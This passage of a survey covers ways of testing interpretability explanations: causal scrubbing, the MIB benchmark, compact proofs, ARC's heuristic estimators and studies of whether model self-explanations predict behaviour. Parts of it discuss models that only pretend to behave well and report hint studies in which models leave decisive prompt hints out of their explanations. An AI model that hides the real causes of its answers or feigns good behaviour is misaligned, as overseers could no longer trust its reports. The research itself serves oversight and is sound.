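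To test a claim that part of a network doesn't matter, Redwood prefers to replace the part's activations with those from other inputs rather than with zeros or averages. Such a claim usually means that the activations carry no relevant information about the current input, but the network may still need them to stay in their normal range. A random draw from real runs removes the information while keeping the activations in that range. The network as a whole may still be in an abnormal state, though, because one run now combines activations from several inputs.

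The usual score is the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%.$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the researcher shuffles the model's outputs among the inputs. The hypothesis that nothing matters scores 0%. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis is specific, because the hypothesis that everything matters allows no harmful replacement and so scores 100%.

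In the two-unit toy network, the hypothesis "unit 1 does it and unit 2 doesn't matter" allows any replacement for unit 2's activation. In this test, $x$ is 0 or 1 equally often, and unit 2 gets a random activation. When $x = 1$, the output is always right. When $x = 0$, the random activation turns unit 2 on half the time and makes the output wrong, an error that setting unit 2 to zero had hidden. The error rate is 25%, compared with 0% for the intact network and 50% for shuffled outputs, so the hypothesis recovers 50% of the difference.

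### The balanced-parentheses study

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes two applications. In the first, a three-layer transformer classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It was right on 99.99% of the random test strings, with a loss of 0.0003.

The team already had an informal explanation. A string of parentheses is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires as many opening as closing parentheses, and the running test requires that, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. One head in the first layer seemed to compute the share of opening parentheses from each position to the end. Blocks of neurons seemed to turn these shares into yes-or-no results for each test. Two later heads seemed to pass on the result of the count test,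 and a third seemed to check the running test at every position.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two late heads carry the count test and one carries the running test | 0.52 | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| As in the row above, with details of how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| As in the second row, with the third head's input specified position by position | 0.97 | 77% |
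| As in the row above, with a more accurate account of the first-layer head's attention | 0.68 | 84% |
| The details in the third and fifth rows together | 1.22 | 72% |

The first revision concerned strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses that start with a closing one. They pass the count test, so the first hypothesis allowed their activations to be swapped into runs on balanced strings. Measurements showed that one of the two heads treated these strings as evidence of imbalance. Once the hypothesis ruled out those swaps, the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody could have told from the 88% alone that a revision was needed. The property they first named and the one the heads track agree on most strings, so swaps based on the wrong property did little damage.

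They also warn against reading the score as a fraction of the model explained, and the last row shows why. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, which the formula converts to a score of 87%. The most detailed hypothesis has a higher loss than that, although its accuracy of 82% beats the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is higher because the scrubbed model often gives a high probability to the wrong answer, which this loss penalizes heavily.

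An explanation can also score high when one of its claims contributes little. A version of the explanation in the third row recovered 88%. When Chan and colleagues replaced the first-layer head's output on those paths with its output on a random string, they still recovered 84%, so the claim about that head's role added only four points.

In one case the score rose for the wrong reason. The researchers took the fourth hypothesis, which recovered 77%, and split the third head's input into terms drawn from separate strings. This more detailed hypothesis allowed more replacements and should have been harder to satisfy, but the score rose to 81% with two terms and 84% with four. They concluded that the separate draws had diluted a signal of imbalance that the hypothesis had missed, so they did not count the gain as support.

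### The induction study

The second application tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "Durs" appears again later. According to the standard account, a head in the first layer records at "ley" that the preceding token was "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "ley", as the prediction.

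An attention head compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions to determine which values to copy. In the standard account, the queries and values come directly from the tokens, and the keys come from the previous-token head. Chan and colleagues tested these three claims separately and then together, on prompts ending in tokens for which induction tends to be useful.

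The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these prompts. When the two induction heads received an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. Each score is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers, so the scores can't be compared with those of the parentheses study, which used shuffled outputs as the zero point.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
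| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, but how their attention varies with the text doesn't matter | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads feed the queries and keys without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As in 2, but for the queries three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
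| 5. As in 4, with a rule for when the previous-token head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovered only 35%. This did not surprise the team, and some of the researchers behind the earlier work on induction heads had guessed roughly the right figure. The low score refutes the claim that these heads rely only on the listed sources, but not the broader claim that they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next.

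Each revision came from a specific idea about what the replacements had destroyed. For instance, many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so transform it in a predictable way, which the induction heads could learn to use. Three heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token, which produces nearly the same output as attending to the current one, although their attention varies considerably between texts.

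The third revision had the highest score but was not the best explanation. It recovered 91% largely by letting four heads behave as they normally do. The fourth recovered five points less, but it included a claim about what three of those heads contribute. The last revision regained three points with a simple rule about quotation marks, full stops and a few short words, which the researchers themselves considered somewhat wrong. Researchers have to judge how much accuracy to give up for a more specific account, because the score can't determine that.

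### Hypotheses that permit the same replacements

Causal scrubbing uses a hypothesis only to decide which activations may replace which others. Two hypotheses that permit the same replacements therefore lead to the same experiment and get the same score.

For the network that adds three numbers, one researcher might say that $L$ holds $a + b$ and another that it holds $2(a + b)$, which the network later halves. Two inputs have the same value of $a + b$ exactly when they have the same value of $2(a + b)$, so both explanations permit the same swaps and the test cannot distinguish them. Redwood Research accepts this limit. The correspondence specifies which nodes match but not how the network encodes a value in its activations, so the test checks only whether inputs that are equivalent under the explanation are also interchangeable in the network. Interchange interventions have the same limit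 because they also copy activations from real runs, which doesn't require specifying how a value is encoded.

A difference of scale is harmless for most purposes, but some other differences are not. If a hypothesis treats a large part of the network as a single node that sorts a list, every correct sorting algorithm permits the same replacements. A researcher who wants to know which algorithm the network uses has to divide the node into steps and find a counterpart for each step in the network.

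The inputs may also fail to separate two hypotheses. In the verb-agreement example, "the subject's number" and "the last noun's number" permit the same swaps on two-word prompts, so both score the same until the researcher adds longer prompts.

Even when two hypotheses permit different replacements, a false one can score well. Chan and colleagues construct a game in which a model must guess the last bit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, and in hard rounds it gains 10 or loses 20. A model with no information about the answer should guess in easy rounds and output "I don't know" in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. Under the false hypothesis that the model has the right answer in hard rounds, the researcher may replace a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the hard round's correct bit.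 This happens half the time, and the scrubbed model's average rises to about 2.6 points because the replacements supply information the model never had.

A surplus this large would look suspicious, but a smaller one could offset the damage from another error in the hypothesis. Chan and colleagues therefore suggested letting an opponent choose further restrictions on the replacements. They treated causal scrubbing as a way to find faults in a hypothesis, not to prove it true.

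### The MIB benchmark

For several years, researchers tested their methods on different models and tasks, so it was hard to tell which worked best. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, gave them common tasks in two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the components and connections that carry a behaviour. In the causal-variable track, it has to find where the network holds a given intermediate value of a proposed algorithm. The benchmark scores this second task using interchange interventions.

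Edge attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at finding causal variables. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained to rewrite an activation as a small number of active features, did no better at this than individual neurons. The comparison favours DAS in one respect, because DAS is trained on the same kind of swap that is used for scoring, while an SAE is trained without any information about the researcher's proposed algorithm. Still, an explanation that uses SAE features as its intermediate values needs separate evidence that the network uses them that way.

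A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop later in 2025 improved on these results. Three teams entered eight circuit methods and made gains by combining several methods and by penalising overly complex solutions. In the causal-variable track, the only team did better with low-dimensional projections and with non-linear ones. The non-linear gains are harder to interpret than those from a rotation, because a more flexible map has more freedom to fit the algorithm to the network, which can raise the score without revealing anything new about how the network computes.

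## The view that the behaviour must follow from the explanation

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both test an explanation by running the network many times. If the outputs match the predictions, the explanation has passed on the inputs tried, but the researcher has learned the behaviour by watching it. A different standard requires that someone with the weights and the explanation be able to work out the behaviour without running the network. For example, if we know why a network adds correctly, we should be able to calculate its accuracy.

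Running the network on every possible input also establishes how often it is right, and requires no understanding. By this standard, an explanation is therefore good to the extent that it lets us derive the result with less computation than running every input, without making the result much less exact. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of keeping AI systems aligned with human interests, funded the project and has since developed a version of the standard that doesn't require proof.

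### Compact proofs

A compact proof comes from a program called a verifier, which examines a network's weights and returns a number that the network's accuracy cannot fall below. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation behind it is false, so a bad explanation can make the number uselessly low but never too high. Researchers measure how much computation the proof takes and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. The extremes are a verifier that returns 0% without doing any work and one that runs every input and returns the exact accuracy.

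A proof in effect ablates the unexplained parts of a network by giving them their worst possible values, so its guarantee holds whatever those parts do.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLPs. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

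| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. For transformers of this kind, a network that is right on all such simplified versions of a sequence must also be right on the sequence itself. The sub-cubic proof reduces the computation further by using what the researchers know about the head's attention. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for what the head copies from them.

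Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs gave looser guarantees but left less of the network's behaviour to measurement. Running every input leaves about a billion free parameters unexplained, the cubic proof about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000. More accurate explanations also gave tighter guarantees. Some proofs treat the head's attention as a single simple pattern, and these gave tighter guarantees for networks closer to that pattern, even when the proofs were equally long.

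A low guaranteed accuracy may result from a poor explanation or from a clumsy proof. The last two rows of the table rest on the same explanation of the network, but a better way of adding two bounds doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

### Why small errors accumulate

Suppose the right answer leads the others by 30 points before we count the contributions of 100 unexplained parts, each of which adds one point to the lead or subtracts one from it. If these contributions are unrelated, they mostly cancel. Their total is typically about 10 points, and the network is right about 99.9% of the time. But a proof must allow for all 100 parts subtracting a point, which would turn the lead into a deficit of 70, so it guarantees nothing unless the researcher can prove that this doesn't happen.

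Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. The table that determines how much attention each number gets is the product of several weight matrices. Replacing the table with a simple pattern causes only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

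They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but a compact proof is supposed to save that work. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up across a network. If so, the difficulty will get worse in networks with many layers.

### Three accounts of one network

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can assess explanations found by any method. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare three explanations of the same kind of network.

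The network has one hidden layer. It receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as one followed by the other. The result is always one of the 120 possible shuffles, which together form a group, written $S_5$.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, started from the fact that each shuffle can be written as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their shuffles. They concluded that the network turns its inputs into such matrices, multiplies them, and converts the product back into a shuffle. They gave four lines of evidence for this account.

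Stander and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached different conclusions. In their account, each neuron sorts the shuffles into classes, called cosets, and treats all members of a class alike. A typical neuron in effect tests whether the combined shuffle sends a certain card to a certain place. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of answers that also don't send that card there.

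Wu and colleagues found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but do not explain how the neurons together produce the answer. The first treats the matrix multiplication as a black box. The second is compatible with many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

In their own account, the network uses a small set $B$ of vectors that the shuffles merely swap among themselves. For $S_5$ this can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card. There is a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, and together these 25 neurons give a candidate answer $z$ the score

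$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\,b' \;\text{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b - b')\big].$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two inputs, $\rho$ gives the matrix for a shuffle, $a$ is a fixed vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$ is the shuffle that changes nothing, so every $b'$ stays where it is. A vector overlaps most with itself, but pairs of identical vectors have a weight of zero. All other pairs have a negative overlap, so the minus sign makes them raise the score of $z$. If $z$ is wrong, the matrix moves some $b'$ onto a different vector $b$, and the large overlap can then lower the score of $z$.

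The score depends only on $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$, so the right answer leads by the same amount whatever the inputs are. A verifier can therefore check an idealised version of the network with a single run instead of 14,400. It then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones and certifies an input if the lead exceeds this difference.

| Account | Average guaranteed accuracy over 100 networks | Average time |
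|---|---|---|
| None (run every input) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication | No useful guarantee found | – |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| Vector sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average of two very different groups. For 45% of the networks the guarantee was at least 95%, and for most of the others it was close to zero. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the account. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Excluding the networks that visibly departed from the account, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues count these failures in favour of the method, since it exposed networks they did not yet understand. But the explanation holds for only about half of the networks trained on this task.

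The 0% for cosets doesn't refute that account. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires judgement, and Wu and colleagues say they may have made some worst-case assumptions stronger than necessary. All the networks they examined fit both earlier descriptions of the neurons. Any pattern of input weights that fits both also fits the new description, so the new account refines the earlier descriptions of individual neurons. It refutes only the stronger claim that either description was enough to explain the network's accuracy.

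The case also shows why a proof can be useful in addition to interventions. Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that account cannot be true, and the results still favoured it. A researcher who relied on those interventions could have accepted the account for a network it doesn't fit.

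### From proofs to heuristic explanations

ARC welcomed the work on compact proofs but concluded that provable guarantees would not work for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof must rule out every harmful interaction between parts of the network, including those nobody has reason to expect.

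Proving that something has no hidden pattern is hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians have no reason to expect any other share. They treat the digits as if they were random and would change their minds if someone found a pattern.

ARC wants to explain neural networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate by treating quantities as independent until there is an argument that they are connected. In the example with 100 unexplained parts, it would treat their contributions as unrelated and estimate an accuracy of about 99.9%. If someone showed that the parts tend to subtract points at the same time, the estimate would fall.

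Circuit researchers already reason like this. When they find that a curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later curve detector, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal unless they have evidence of one. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the transformers that find the largest number. Because ARC approximated the error terms instead of assuming the worst case, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were.

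An estimate can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed an important connection. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure, but it has no proof that the search has found everything that matters.

### Surprise accounting

A researcher who compares two proofs may find that one is shorter and the other gives a better guarantee, with no common unit in which to weigh them. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes to measure both complexity and fit in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so one coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The total for an explanation is

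$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise left in the behaviour}.$$

The first term counts the facts that the explanation cites but doesn't explain. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Both halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. If we treat each output as a fair coin flip, this result has a surprise of 256 bits.

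We first notice that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR of two unrelated coin flips is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to $256 \times \log_2(1/0.75)$, or 106.25 bits.

Next, we can compare the NOT gates in the two halves. In the first layer, whenever an input has a NOT gate in one half, it has none in the other. In later layers, corresponding inputs either both have one or both lack one. This pattern covers 15 pairs and takes 15 bits to specify. It makes the two halves somewhat likely to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 78.125%.

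Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This covers seven pairs and takes 7 bits to state. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it means the two halves always give opposite results. One of them must therefore be TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
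| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The best explanation here is a proof, but ARC doesn't require one. If a network has memorised a set of facts, even a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total.

The third row shows one difficulty in searching for explanations automatically. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves only slightly more, so it looks almost worthless until we find the pattern of AND and OR gates. A program that kept only large immediate improvements could stop at about 107 bits. The totals also depend on what we would expect without an explanation. The final OR gate takes 1 bit only because we assumed that AND and OR were equally likely, and we have no such obvious starting assumption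 for a trained network.

### New information and predictable errors

A heuristic explanation can change as new arguments come in, so it needs a standard for how it should change. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

They illustrate this with the sum $Y$ of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Before we calculate any of them, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the best estimate of the sum is 90. We then calculate that the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, and the estimate rises to 90.5. The next digit is 4, and the estimate returns to 90. After all twenty calculations it reaches the exact answer, 78.

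The estimate of 90 was 12 too high, but it was not a mistake, because it was the best estimate from what we had calculated so far. It would have been a mistake if we had already had reason to expect a lower sum, since we should then have lowered it at once.

Christiano and colleagues write $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ for the estimate of a quantity $Y$ from a set of arguments $\Pi$. Earlier work suggested that a good estimator should estimate a written-out constant correctly, be consistent with proofs, and be linear, meaning that its estimate of a weighted sum of two quantities is the same weighted sum of its estimates of each.

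They add two conditions. The first is iterated estimation. For any smaller set of arguments $\Pi' \subseteq \Pi$,

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

Our best guess about a future estimate should be our present estimate. After the first calculation our estimate is 90.5, so we expect it to be 90.5 after the second. It turns out to be 90, but we could not have known that it would fall.

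The second condition is error orthogonality. For all quantities $X$ and $Y$, and all sets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ contained in $\Pi$,

$$\mathbb{G}\Big(\big(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)\big)\cdot \mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi_1) \;\Big|\; \Pi_2\Big) = 0.$$

The first factor is the error in the estimate of $Y$. The condition means that an estimate of some other quantity, based on arguments we have already used, should not help us predict that error. If it did, we could use it to improve the estimate of $Y$. Someone with an argument that we haven't used may still be able to predict our error. For example, a person who knows that the first digit is 5 can tell that our original estimate of 90 was probably 0.5 too low.

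The rule separates an incomplete explanation of a neural network from a biased one. Suppose the estimated accuracy falls from 99% to 97% when a researcher points out an interaction between two attention heads. The earlier explanation was incomplete, but its estimate may still have been reasonable. If almost every newly discovered interaction lowers the estimate, the starting assumptions are probably too optimistic. With a proven lower bound, a better proof can only raise the best available guarantee.

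Meeting the two conditions is not enough to make an estimator good. Christiano and colleagues point out that a program might satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own future estimates and returning its current estimate. The conditions are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because they concern its estimates of its own output.

They therefore tried a condition that someone could check from outside. Over a stated distribution of problems, the error should be uncorrelated with a chosen predictor $X$:

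$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

In one test problem, computing a linear estimator that met the condition was intractable in general, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. In another, the estimator that met it sometimes gave negative estimates for a quantity that had to be positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, so the rule against predictable errors still lacks a satisfactory formal version.

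### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle holds that, with a suitable explanation, one can always get an estimate at least as good by analysing the network's structure, using the same amount of computation.

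More precisely, let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ specifies a question and $x$ is a random input. For every $\theta$ there should be an explanation $\pi$, no longer than roughly the size of the network, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

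The right-hand side is the error we would expect from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and the estimator may take about as long as those runs would. The question $c$ is random so that the explanation cannot simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose an explanation gives us reason to expect an average output of 0, but we run 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's estimator should return only $100/2^n$ until it receives an argument explaining why the other inputs would behave the same way.

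ARC cares about this because sampling is poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about $10^{18}$ runs to observe it once by sampling. If we know what the three conditions are and that they are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

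These explanations need not be readable by humans. ARC expects that they may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and that a program would use them to calculate the answer. This is a major difference from the other standards, because an explanation could fully meet ARC's standard without helping any researcher understand the model's behaviour.

### Objections about finding explanations

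David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left with serious doubts about the programme. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he questions ARC's belief that every surprising fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. He worries even more about facts that a network has simply learned from its training data.

A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes a good deal of American history, which no analysis of the weights could recover, so it seems sensible to accept as a brute fact about the data that "Obama" follows "Barack". But if researchers also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, they will never find out whether the model is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to accept without explanation.

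Matolcsi also doubted that an automatic search would prioritise the right explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its available compute rediscovering gravity before it reached anything related to deception. A commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since it determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives. Matolcsi answered that training only has to make the model perform well, whereas ARC's search must also reliably explain deception that has no effect on performance.

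ARC initially conceded that it could not avoid brute facts in any realistic application. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that it now aims to explain everything that follows from the computation alone, and accepts brute facts only about the data. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* had listed the value of a queen relative to a pawn in chess as a regularity that might have no further explanation. Under the new view, this regularity needs one, because it follows from the rules and how the players choose their moves.

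On this view, "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about the data, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that favours simple facts would not include it as a brute fact. The search also no longer has to select which behaviours to explain, because it builds one explanation of the whole model during training. The estimator works out unimportant details when a question requires them.

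In principle, this answers the charge that ARC has nowhere to draw the line. It also makes the task much larger, as the reply acknowledges, and ARC has not yet shown that it can explain a realistic trained network this way.

The computation needed to find an explanation is another obstacle. ARC hopes it will be no more than was needed to train the network, but even that much would double the total. In the worst case, it may be impossible to find an explanation from the finished weights, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore proposes to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

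### Where the programme stands in 2026

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a random multilayer perceptron more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as means and correlations, and calculates how they change from layer to layer. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve these estimates.

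However, random networks have little structure to explain, and the programme depends on explaining the structure that training creates. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The 2026 account says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into an explanation that improves an estimate, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". It also says that ARC has spent very little time on concrete problems involving real-world data.

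The gap to current AI systems is therefore still enormous. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organisation's executive director, gives the example of testing GPT-5.6 on randomly generated maths problems. Nobody can derive the model's accuracy on these problems from its weights, even though it is easy to measure.

The director thinks it very likely that such behaviour has an explanation in principle. He sees a less than even chance that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the behaviours themselves, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

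## The view that the explanation must predict what the model does on changed inputs

Usually nobody knows the true causes of a large language model's behaviour, so researchers can't check an explanation against them. But they can use the explanation to predict what the model will do on a changed input, and then run the model to test the prediction. For example, if a misleading word in the prompt supposedly caused a wrong answer, replacing that word should correct the answer.

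Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs, whether the explanation comes from a person, a tool or the model itself. Unlike ARC's standard, it requires that the observer be able to use the explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful to it, but a person can predict almost nothing from them.

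### Explanations that models give of themselves

Chen and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its other answers. Earlier studies of written explanations had tested predictions on the input being explained, but an explanation may give away the answer to that input. Chen and colleagues used new inputs instead. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The reader has to predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

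In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. Language models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation, and human readers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. Readers could use common knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores, to infer from "Omnivores can use chopsticks" that pigs can use chopsticks. The question of whether pigs can use chopsticks would not count for the explanation "Omnivores can eat meat", which implies nothing about chopsticks.

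The precision of an explanation is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[\,h(x') = o(x')\,\right].$$

$C^*$ is the set of questions with an implied answer, $h(x')$ is the implied answer, and $o(x')$ is the model's output. Precision alone could favour explanations that apply only to near-copies of the original question, so Chen and colleagues also report generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$. The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" is more general in this sense than "Muslims do not consume pork".

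GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored 77% either way. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two methods, although they had expected reasoning written before the answer to reveal more about how the model reached it. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that it was not hard to find pork belly there.

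When people rated explanations for factual correctness and logic, their scores had almost no correlation with the explanations' precision (0.012), although different raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.388. Training a model to give explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

The measure can at least detect very bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made the models justify answers they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But a precision of about 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would have predicted the answers with no explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds this comparison by testing people and language models in two phases to see whether the explanation improves their predictions.

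### Hints planted in the prompt

Researchers can be more certain of a cause if they introduce it themselves. In a hint test, they add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice question. If the model answers B with the hint but not without it, the hint affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues used such tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) confirms the earlier finding that models rarely acknowledge the hint unless researchers train them to. A reader who trusts an explanation that omits a decisive hint will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint.

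*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given. If so, tests that count mentions of the hint overstate how often explanations are misleading.

Even an explanation that mentions the hint may not predict what the model would do without it. Karvonen and colleagues gave models posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion as a hint. They then showed the responses to Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and asked it why the models had answered as they did. Opus attributed the answer to the user's opinion every time, whether or not removing that opinion would have changed the answer, so its explanations could not help anyone tell which answers depended on the hint.

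Success with hints also may not carry over to other questions. In 2026, Hase and Potts trained models to produce more faithful chains of thought. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

By contrast, Mayne and colleagues report in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that models' explanations do help predict their behaviour, based on a study of classification decisions made from tables of data. Karvonen and colleagues studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where the explanations of untrained models did not help. They suggest that the difference in tasks may account for the different results. A decision based on a table has few possible causes, whereas almost anything in a long conversation might have influenced the response.

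### Edits to behaviours found in real conversations

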